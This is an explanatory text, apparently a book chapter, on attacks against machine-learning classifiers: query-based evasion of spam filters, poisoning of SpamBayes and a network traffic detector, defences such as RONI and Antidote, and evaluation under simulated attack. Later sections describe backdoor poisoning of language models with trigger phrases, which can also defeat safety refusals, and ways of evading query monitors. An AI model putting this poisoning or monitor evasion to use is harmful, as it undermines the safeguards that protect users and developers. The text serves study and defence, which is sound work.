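Most spam filters of the time checked only whether a word was present, so a spammer could not adjust a feature by just the right amount. Lowd and Meek proved that for such filters, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. Suppose the other words have whole-number scores and the given word has a very small one. The given word then changes the verdict only in a message whose other scores add up to exactly the threshold, and finding such a message is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem.

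The spammer doesn't need the answer, at least when all changes are equally undesirable to the spammer. The procedure starts from the delivered message and counts each way it differs from the ideal advertisement as a change. It undoes any unnecessary change, then tries to replace two changes with one, and stops when it can do neither.

The method can be tried on the four-word filter from the 2004 game, which scored "viagra" 3.0, "free" 1.5, "meeting" −2.0 and "thesis" −1.0, with a threshold of 1.0. The spammer wants to send "viagra, free" and knows that "meeting, thesis", four changes away, gets through. The message still gets through when the spammer puts "viagra" back. The filter then blocks it if the spammer also puts "free" back or drops "meeting", but lets it through if the spammer drops "thesis". The message is now "viagra, meeting", two changes from the ideal, and the filter blocks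 it when the spammer tries either of those changes. After six test messages, the spammer has the same disguise that Dalvi and colleagues' spammer calculated from full knowledge of the scores.

The procedure doesn't always find the disguise with the fewest changes, but the one it finds never has more than twice that many. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current one combined, and the procedure would have replaced those two with it.

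Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, another method that adds up word scores. The filters had almost 290,000 features. The attacker knew only a list of words to try: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 English words picked at random. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times, and counted each word added or disguised as one change.

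| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
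| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, and the guaranteed limit was twice the minimum. A list of random words worked nearly as well as the whole dictionary and needed about a tenth as many test messages. The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes to evade because more of its words had large scores.

These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the two starting messages never changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer would get past this by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair. The filter also stayed the same throughout, and they left open whether what a spammer learns about it would still be useful after retraining. They expected someone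 who knew about spam to need far fewer messages, since they had designed the procedure to be easy to analyse.

### Filters with curved boundaries

Lowd and Meek's results cover filters that add up scores. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended them to any filter for which either the blocked or the delivered messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. One example is an intrusion detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

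Suppose the blocked region is convex and costs add up feature by feature. The messages within a given cost of the ideal one form a diamond with two corners for each feature, one for raising it and one for lowering it. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything in between, because the region is convex, so the minimal cost must be higher. If it delivers any corner, the attacker has a disguise at that cost. The attacker therefore tests the corners, adjusts the size of the diamond and tests again. With 1,000 features and an initial range of possible costs from 1 to 1,000, seven rounds bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum, using at most 14,000 queries. A refined version needs fewer queries, and when the filter is linear it also needs fewer than Lowd and Meek's method. No method can always succeed with fewer queries than there are features.

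Reconstructing a convex boundary in general takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, so evading such a filter can be far easier than copying it. But if the attacker measures how far a message is from the ideal one by straight-line distance, evading a filter with a convex blocked region can also take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the features and can produce any combination of them, which a spammer or malware author often can't do. They also ignored the need to stay unnoticed, although their attacker's queries all start from the message the attacker wants to send.

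### A key and a boundary

Kerckhoffs' principle works for ciphers because guessing the key is hopeless. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and each wrong guess rules out only one. An attacker can find a filter's threshold much faster, because the verdict on each well-chosen test message halves the range where the threshold could lie. Twenty messages locate it to within a millionth of its original range. This search works because a filter has to treat similar messages alike to recognise new spam, whereas ciphers are designed so that a nearly correct key is useless.

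Lowd and Meek described a filter that would resist test messages. It delivers only two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who knows one of them and would prefer to send the other can only guess, and with 50 possible words there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to try. The filter in effect requires a password, so it is no use to anyone who wants mail from strangers.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) showed in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn any type of rule from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently learn that defender's rule, to any desired accuracy, from examples labelled with its verdicts. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm and doesn't need to choose the test messages, as long as they resemble ordinary traffic. In experiments on the Enron email collection, the better of two learning methods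 produced the filter that was easier to copy.

Cryptographers have treated the internal weights of a neural network like a cipher's key. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain that an attacker who sees only the network's verdicts can learn about the weights from points on the boundary between two answers. Their attack needed polynomially many queries but exponential computing time, and they demonstrated it on networks with at most four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) reported a method that also takes polynomial time in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. Ito, Miura and Todo later asked in a paper's title whether such extraction is "really polynomial", and cryptographers were still looking for more efficient versions in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic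 Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Evasion requires much less than the full set of weights, so an evader can ignore the dispute.

### Choosing the filter at random

The defender in Dritsoula and colleagues' game chose a threshold at random. Vorobeychik and Li analysed a defender who trains two filters and picks one at random for each message. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages and the defender uses the first with probability p, the best copy an attacker can build from test messages is wrong on a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p). This error is largest, at Δ/2, when the defender uses each filter half the time.

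Choosing at random between two filters helps little when both are accurate. Two filters that are each wrong on 3% of messages can disagree on at most 6%, so the attacker's copy mispredicts the defender's decision on at most 3%. A message designed to evade one filter fails only if the defender uses the other and the two disagree on that message. If they disagree on a fraction Δ of messages, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which here is at least 97%. To bring this down to 80%, the filters would have to disagree on 40% of messages, and at least one of them would then be wrong on 20% or more.

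Against targeted attacks, the defender's best policy was to choose between the two filters at random with equal probability, however accurate each one was. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender usually did best to use the more accurate filter every time. Vorobeychik and Li found the same trade-off in their Enron tests. Randomising between two filters built on different halves of the features made copying harder, but the advantage faded as the training set grew and the filters became more alike. Even so, they did not recommend bad filters as a defence. A spammer can also resend a message in the hope of reaching the other filter, so if one delivery in several attempts is enough, random choice only increases the number of messages the spammer has to send.

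Another approach is to make the random choice once and keep it secret, which is closer to a real key. Anagram, a detector that looks for unusual short sequences in network traffic, has a version that processes each packet with a secret random mask. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) describes how an attacker who can briefly send the detector chosen inputs recovers the mask, which makes evasion easier than it would have been without randomisation. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

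### Keeping features in reserve

Designers can also hide which features matter. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that hiding everything would break Kerckhoffs' principle, but argued for hiding this narrower piece of information so that the defender can recover after an attack.

Suppose legitimate messages have ten features that malicious ones lack. A strict filter accepts only messages with all ten. An attacker who includes or omits each feature at random gets past it about once in 1,024 attempts, but a message that succeeds has all ten features, so the defender can't use any of them to tell it from a legitimate one. A simple filter checks for only one feature. Half of all random attempts get past it, but only one in 512 of those has all ten features, so the defender can usually retrain the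 filter on one of the other nine and catch the attacker again.

The feature in use is easy to replace, but the defender has only a few in reserve, and the attacker uses one up each time. The defender must also accept that the filter is easier to evade at the start, which makes sense only if a few successful attacks do little damage and are noticed quickly. Sethi and colleagues are therefore proposing that the designer plan a reactive defence in advance.

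### Limits on queries and answers

The other way to protect a filter is to give attackers fewer or worse answers. An image classifier that reports its confidence lets an attacker estimate which small changes will help. Its owner can prevent this by rounding the scores, adding noise or returning only a verdict. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that attacks using only an image classifier's verdicts often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Removing the scores therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

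Giving wrong answers on purpose hurts the defender more than the attacker. Sethi and colleagues mention a filter that gives the correct verdict only 80% of the time. If the filter errs at random on each copy, a spammer who sends nine copies of every test message and takes the majority verdict will be right about 98% of the time, while the filter's owner finds one message in five in the wrong folder. A mail service could hide verdicts from senders, but it has to show them to recipients, and a spammer can also be a recipient.

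The remaining defence is to count and monitor queries. A limit on queries per account works only if accounts are hard to get. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which tests monitoring of individual chatbot users, assumes that the provider can tie activity to a stable account. It acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts by setting up each one with a different means of payment or verification. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that some attackers will go to this trouble. The company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of sending its Claude models over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. At that rate of roughly 670 requests per account, a spammer could send the 9,000 test messages in Lowd and Meek's easiest case from 14 accounts.

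Providers can instead look for suspicious patterns across all accounts. Blacklight, a monitor for image classifiers, stores fingerprints of all users' past queries and flags a new query whose fingerprint overlaps heavily with a stored one. Lee and colleagues evaded it by modifying a standard attack to produce similar pictures with different fingerprints. Their own monitor adds secret randomness to the fingerprints, then tests whether the classifier's scores for a run of similar pictures depend on one another. In an attack they do, because the attacker chooses each picture based on the last answer, whereas similar frames from a security camera should show no such pattern. This monitor caught all the attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the harmless ones, while other leading monitors caught 97% and wrongly flagged up to 42%. Even a 6% rate could produce many false alarms at a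 busy service, where nearly all sequences are harmless.

The fullest recent test concerns copying chatbots rather than evading filters. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts shared the work and each sent no more queries than an ordinary user. The monitor used only the queries, taken from a large public log of real conversations, to look for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor detected campaigns built from a set of mathematics problems in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that checked each account separately detected almost none. When half of each account's queries were ordinary, only one of Khilar's three main detectors still worked, in 50% to 96% of weeks.

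Several conditions weaken this result. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. An attacker who started slowly, while the monitor was still learning what normal traffic looked like, cut the best detector's success from 98% to 32%. Customers testing the chatbot on a standard set of problems set off the alarm as often as the copiers did.

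Khilar traces these failures to ordinary users also acting in groups, for instance when a class has the same homework. If groups of real users behave exactly like a campaign in one week out of ten, a monitor that allows false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch that campaign at most 10% of the time. Some attackers already exploit this by passing on the requests of real customers. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of one relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day.

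Someone trying to evade a spam filter or image classifier is easier to spot in one way, because their test messages are variations on a single item. But they also need far fewer test messages, and they can practise on a copy of the filter they built themselves, without sending the provider anything.

Khilar identifies one secret that an attacker cannot learn by probing, because it doesn't exist until the provider uses it. The secret is a random schedule for slowing down a suspicious group of accounts. The provider checks whether the work moves to other accounts at exactly the times of the slowdowns. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but between 82% and 98% of the time it also flagged legitimate teams that had backup accounts. With twelve one-week periods, the test takes three months.

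## Attacks on the data a filter is retrained on

Test messages do not change a filter. But once spam starts to arrive, the owner usually retrains the filter on recent mail, which includes whatever the attacker has sent. Retraining therefore gives the attacker a second way to attack the filter, by poisoning its training data. Barreno and colleagues called the adaptability of machine learning a vulnerability for this reason.

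Some of the first targets were programs that wrote their own blocking rules, and Huang and colleagues describe two. Autograph looked for machines that behaved as if infected by a worm, then derived rules from the traffic they sent. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok showed that an attacker's machine could scan the network to attract suspicion, then send packets that resembled a service's legitimate traffic, causing Autograph to block that service. Polygraph learned the signatures of viruses that change their form. An attacker could put irrelevant features into the early copies, wait until Polygraph had made them part of the signature, and then leave them out of later copies.

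The Berkeley group measured how much data an attacker needs in two further cases, a spam filter and a detector of unusual network traffic.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes scores words by counting. Suppose the training mail contains N_S spam messages and N_H good ones, and a word appears in n_S of the spam messages and n_H of the good ones. Its raw score estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam:

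raw score = N_H · n_S / (N_H · n_S + N_S · n_H)

A word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, has a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore pulls the scores of rare words towards 0.5. With n = n_S + n_H and the default settings, the formula is:

word score = (0.5 + n · raw score) / (1 + n)

The word that appeared once now scores 0.75. SpamBayes gives a new message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, those furthest from 0.5. It files the message as good if the score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as unsure in between.

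Each word's score depends on that word's counts and the totals of spam and good mail, but not on the other words in a message. A single email containing 90,000 different words can therefore raise 90,000 scores at once.

### The dictionary attack

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed emailing the victim a whole dictionary. They assumed that the victim retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, and that the attacker's messages end up in the training mail labelled as spam. Careful labelling does not help the victim, because the messages really are spam.

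The effect on a word depends on how often the word appears in good mail. In this example, a mailbox contains 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 good ones, and the attacker adds 101 copies of the dictionary, about 1% of the training mail.

| Word | Good messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| thesis | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
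| turbine | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Poisoned training emails barely change the spam scores of common words but greatly change those of rare ones. A given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but most emails contain several rare words, so an attacker who poisons all the rare words will affect a lot of legitimate mail.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the experiments on a larger scale, using a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the Enron archive. With 101 attack messages added to a mailbox of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 18% of good mail when the attacker used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The rate was 37% when the attacker used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and frequent misspellings, and 96% for a hypothetical attack containing every possible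 word. Nelson counted good mail marked "unsure" as misclassified, because a user who has to search a folder of doubtful messages gains little from the filter.

The attack adds far more text than the figure of 1% suggests. When copies of the English dictionary made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as all the other training mail together. A limit of 5,000 words and other tokens per message would affect fewer than 1% of the good messages in the collection, but the attacker can get around it by splitting the dictionary. A list of 25,000 words fits into five messages of 5,000, so getting each word into the training mail 101 times takes 505 messages, about 5% of the mailbox.

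Between 2006 and 2010, Nelson's colleagues received emails that looked like attempts to poison a filter's training data. The emails consisted of long strings of unusual words and advertised nothing. There were too few of them to poison a large commercial filter.

### Blocking one expected email

The focused attack targets a single message. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to disappear can guess much of its vocabulary, such as the names of the company, its products and its staff, and send the victim spam containing those words. After the filter is retrained on that spam, the real bid looks like spam to it. The attack emails are short and should not affect the rest of the victim's mail.

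In Nelson's experiments, the attacker knew half of the words in the target email. Adding 101 attack messages to a mailbox of 10,000 made SpamBayes file the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. The figure was only 32% in the 2008 experiments, which used 100 attack messages and a mailbox of 5,000. The attacker in those experiments had a one-half chance of guessing each word, so the share known varied from message to message, and some targets were very short. Nelson fixed the share and used only targets of more than 100 words, so the result applies better to a detailed bid than to a two-line reply.

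Both attacks assume that the victim labels the attacker's mail as spam. Nelson also tested an attack in which the victim trains the filter on the attacker's messages as good mail. These harmless-looking messages were built from ordinary text but had the same headers as advertisements the spammer would send later. SpamBayes normally missed about 10% of these advertisements, but it missed more than 80% once the attack messages made up 1% of the training mail. Nelson thought this attack less realistic because it needs users who mistake such messages for good mail or don't bother to correct the filter.

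### Screening the training mail

The main defence the Berkeley researchers tried was data sanitisation, the removal of harmful examples before training. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message by training two small filters, one with the message and one without it, and comparing them on a quiz set of mail with known labels. Nelson repeated the comparison on three samples of 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages. RONI rejects a message as too damaging if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the median effect of 50 ordinary messages.

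The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defense caught every dictionary message. In mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, the Usenet attack left only 47% of good mail correctly filed, and screening with RONI restored this to 95%. The figure was 97% without any attack, so screening left it about two points lower, although the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%. RONI also wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. It requires the owner to train several filters for every message received, and the filter may learn about new kinds of spam more slowly, because the first examples of a new kind can look harmful.

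Against the focused attack, RONI did much less. This table gives the share of target emails that SpamBayes still filed as good when attack messages made up 1% of the training mail:

| Share of the target's words that the attacker guessed | Without screening | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI tests messages on a quiz set of mail that has already arrived, so it often misses the focused attack, which harms a specific future email. Even when the attacker knew every word of that email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

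A second defence reset the filter's two thresholds and left the training mail unchanged. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as good mail, so a suitable threshold might still separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the mail and chose thresholds that worked on the other half. The filter then never filed good mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack was only 1% of the mailbox.

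Some SpamBayes users may already have been screening the mail they used for training. After the paper reached the project's mailing list, a participant suggested implementing RONI. Van Gasse (2008) replied that training the filter by hand and choosing messages intuitively probably amounted to something similar.

### Teaching a network monitor to accept a flood

The second Berkeley study, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), concerned a detector for attacks that overwhelm a target with traffic. The detector monitored a backbone network, the high-capacity links that join regional networks. The researchers used traffic data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. Traffic can enter at any node and leave at any node, which makes 144 possible flows. The detector has only the total volume on each of 54 links, so it must infer an unusual flow from those totals.

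The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main patterns in data. The 54 numbers from each time interval form one point in a 54-dimensional space. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, partly because a few very large flows account for most of it, so the points lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions. To find this surface, PCA subtracts each link's average, finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along these four directions, which it treats as normal, and a leftover part. If the leftover is too large, it raises an alarm.

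An example with two links shows how an attacker can exploit this. Traffic on link A varies a lot and traffic on link B hardly at all, so the points form a long, flat cloud and the normal direction runs along A. A flood on B moves a point straight up from the cloud, so all of the flood ends up in the leftover. Suppose the attacker sends extra traffic over B for a week before the flood, mostly at busy times. The cloud then tilts towards B, and after retraining so does the normal direction. If the normal direction ends up 30 degrees from the direction of the flood, the leftover is half as large as before, and its square, which the detector uses, falls to a quarter.

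The extra traffic, which the researchers called chaff, has to vary, because a constant stream would only raise the average, which PCA subtracts. The attacker also has to choose when to send it, and the study compared attackers who knew different amounts about the traffic. One knew nothing and added chaff at random. Another knew the current volume on the link where the chaff entered the network, and could add more when traffic was already heavy. A third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is impossible in practice but gave an upper limit on the attack's effect.

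The detector missed 3.67% of floods when it wasn't poisoned, and 28% when the second attacker added enough chaff to raise average traffic on the links by 10%. Adding more principal components to the model didn't protect it.

A sudden 10% rise might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a slow version called Boiling Frog. The owner retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the current detector flags. In the first week the attacker adds a little chaff. Most of it passes unflagged, enters the training data and tilts the model slightly, so the detector tolerates a little more the next week. The researchers tried weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The chaff doubles in five weeks at 15% and in about 14 weeks at 5%, and both rates produced many more missed floods within a few weeks. The slower rates took many weeks but were harder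 to notice.

The weekly cleaning fails because last week's model decides what is clean, and the attacker has already influenced that model. The owner could keep all past data so that each new week counts for less. Nelson and colleagues studied a simpler detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of the average, and showed that when all past data is kept, the amount of data an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far the average has to move. But keeping everything also makes the model slower to follow legitimate changes in traffic.

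### Two threat models

The two attackers had different powers, which is why the attacks look so different.

| | SpamBayes | Network detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels the training data | The user, usually correctly | Nobody; training uses whatever the detector has not flagged |
| What the attacker can add | Whole messages | Extra traffic on top of other people's |
| What the attacker cannot do | Write headers, or have messages trained as good mail | Delay or remove traffic, exceed a link's capacity, or falsify the volume reports |
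| What the attacker knows | The algorithm, and anything from the victim's language to most of one email | The algorithm, and anything from nothing about the traffic to all of it |
| Limit on the attack | Number of messages | Amount of added traffic |

One message can change a word's count by at most one, because the word is either in the email or not, but it can change the counts of any number of words. The SpamBayes attacker therefore puts as many words as possible in each message. Traffic volume on a link is limited only by the link's capacity, so the network attacker needs to alter traffic on only the few links along one route.

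The users' labels limited the SpamBayes attacker mostly to false positives. The network detector was trained on unlabeled traffic, so an attacker could poison that traffic to hide a flood.

### A detector that ignores extreme values

RONI needs a quiz set with known labels, which the network detector didn't have. Rubinstein and colleagues instead changed how the detector learns. PCA finds the direction with the greatest variance, and variance squares each point's distance from the average, so a few extreme points can dominate the result. Their detector, Antidote, uses a version of PCA developed by Christophe Croux and colleagues that replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median.

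The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 50, the variance becomes 362 and the median absolute deviation is still 1. But an attacker who controls more than half of the values can move the median too.

Rubinstein and colleagues also changed the alarm threshold. The original formula assumed that the leftovers followed a bell curve, but large leftovers occurred in real traffic more often than a bell curve predicts. With the new directions, the old threshold would have flagged too much ordinary traffic.

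According to Nelson, moderate amounts of chaff made the original detector little better than guessing, while Antidote's performance fell much less. Antidote missed fewer floods, rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly all of the 144 flows. On clean traffic, it was slightly worse than the original in both missed floods and false alarms. Nelson called this loss insignificant, but it still makes the original the better detector if no one poisons the data, so the choice depends on how likely the owner thinks poisoning is.

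### How many documents poison a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text, much of it from public web pages that anybody can write or edit. Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, which suggests that larger models are safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The attack was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random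 tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, as was previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

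The SpamBayes formula offers one way to understand this. If a word never appears in clean mail, ten attack messages give it a score of 0.95 whether the mailbox contains a thousand messages or a million. If the word also appears in clean mail, its clean count grows with the mailbox, so the attacker must send more messages to have the same effect. In Nelson's experiments, the dictionary attack did about equally well on mailboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages when it made up the same share of them. A trigger phrase is like the first kind of word, since it almost never appears in clean text. This is only an analogy, because language models are far more complicated than word counts. Souly and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the poisoned text's smaller share of the training data.

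The same pattern appeared in safety training, the later stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary requests, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a harmful answer. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same result. Without the trigger, the models still refused, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor. A screening method such as RONI would have the same difficulty here as with the focused attack, because its quiz set would have to include the trigger.

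An attacker would not find it hard to place this many documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. It is less certain that a backdoor would last. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives, and an attacker might need more documents to teach a model more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish.

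Poisoning gives the defender one advantage that evasion does not, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before training, and the developer can search the data and examine the finished model with methods chosen afterwards.

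## Testing a classifier against simulated attacks before deployment

The Berkeley researchers tested SpamBayes and the network detector by writing their own attacks. Other teams did the same for other systems, but each invented its own attack and measure of damage, so a designer with a different classifier had to start again. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) generalized these experiments into a procedure that a designer can follow before release.

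Ordinary testing can't show how a classifier will perform under attack, because it relies on stationarity, the assumption that the data's distribution won't change. In cross-validation, the standard method, a designer splits the collected data into parts, trains on some, tests on the rest, and repeats the process with different parts held out. The test items therefore always come from the same collection as the training items.

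### The procedure

1. Write the threat model. The attacker's goal becomes a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that arrives. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the finished classifier's weights, and any answers the classifier gives to test messages. Capability covers whether the attacker can reach the training data, the later items or both, whether the attacker can change the proportion of harmful items, how many items the attacker can alter, and which features can change and by how much.
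2. Work out the attack that best serves the goal within those limits.
3. Build training and test sets that contain the attack.
4. Train the classifier, measure its performance, and repeat with a stronger attacker.

For the third step, the researchers treat each class of items as a mixture:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, altered) · p(altered | Y) + p(X | Y, unaltered) · p(unaltered | Y)

Unaltered items come from the old data, and altered ones come from the simulated attack. If the analyst assumes that spammers disguise 30% of their messages, each spam message in the test set has a 30% chance of coming from the simulated attack. The training and test sets have separate settings, so simulating an evasion attack changes only the test set.

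Biggio, Fumera and Roli applied the procedure to three systems, with a different attacker for each:

| | Spam filter | Login by face and fingerprint | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get as much spam as possible delivered | Pass as one particular user | Get as many intrusions as possible past the detector |
| Knowledge | Every detail of the finished filter | The user's identity and the traits the system checks | The features and the type of classifier |
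| Capability | Add or disguise up to a set number of words per message | Present a perfect copy of one trait | Supply up to half of the training data |

### Eight spam filters

In the spam example, a designer has to choose a learning method and the number of words the filter should use. One method is the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between spam and good mail. The other is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a message is spam. Here both produce a filter that adds up word weights, as naive Bayes does.

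The mail came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. The researchers trained the filters on the first 10,000 messages in chronological order and tested them on the next 10,000. They used two methods, each with the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most informative words, which made eight filters.

The simulated spammer knows every weight and may change up to n words in each message. Each change counts equally toward this limit, so the spammer does not have to solve the knapsack problem of the 2004 game. The spammer can find the best attack by ranking all the words by the absolute value of their weights and working down the list, stopping after n changes. The spammer disguises a word if it has a positive weight and is in the message, and adds it if it has a negative weight and is missing.

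On the four-word filter from the 2004 game, the new spammer considers the words in the order "viagra" (3.0), "meeting" (−2.0), "free" (1.5) and "thesis" (−1.0). The advertisement "viagra, free" starts with a score of 4.5. Disguising "viagra" lowers it to 1.5, which is still above the threshold of 1.0, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.5. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer left "viagra" alone because the game heavily penalized disguising it, and stopped as soon as the message got through. The new spammer pushes the score as low as possible, so that the message still arrives if the owner makes the threshold somewhat stricter.

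Blocking good mail is worse than letting spam through, so the researchers considered only thresholds at which a filter blocks at most 10% of good mail. They plotted the share of spam caught against the share of good mail blocked and measured the area under the curve over that range. Scores run from 0 for a filter that catches no spam to 0.1 for a perfect filter.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so a designer who ran only the ordinary test could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different speeds, reaching zero once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every strength of attack, so the designer should choose it.

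A likely reason for the difference is that some filters spread their weights over more words. Suppose an advertisement scores 10 on two filters, one giving 2 points to each of five words and the other giving half a point to each of twenty. Disguising five words lowers the first score to 0 and the second only to 7.5. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that a model relying on a few features may be easier to evade. But a spammer can paste fifty innocent words under an advertisement in seconds, so even the best of the eight filters is weak against someone who knows its weights.

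### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. It is now common in research on image classifiers, where attack strength means how much the attacker may change a picture. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes it as the main tool for judging robustness. A single attack success rate gives only one point on the curve, and in the spam example the eight filters look the same as one another at zero changes and again at fifty. The area under the curve can also mislead. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), it depends partly on a classifier's accuracy before the attack, so it does not fairly compare classifiers whose initial accuracy differs.

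A designer can also draw one curve for each level of the attacker's knowledge. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) does this for detectors of malicious PDF files that count keywords describing a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the simulated attacker could only add them. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got a malicious file past a linear SVM almost every time. An attacker who didn't know the weights, and trained a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled, did only slightly worse.

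The PDF experiments also show that a weak attack can make a classifier look safer than it is. For a linear SVM, the attacker can read the best changes directly from the weights. If the boundary is curved, the attacker's search can get stuck where the detector still flags the file and no small change lowers its score. When the researchers steered the search towards files that resembled harmless ones, the attack succeeded much more often against one curved SVM.

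### A login system and a network monitor

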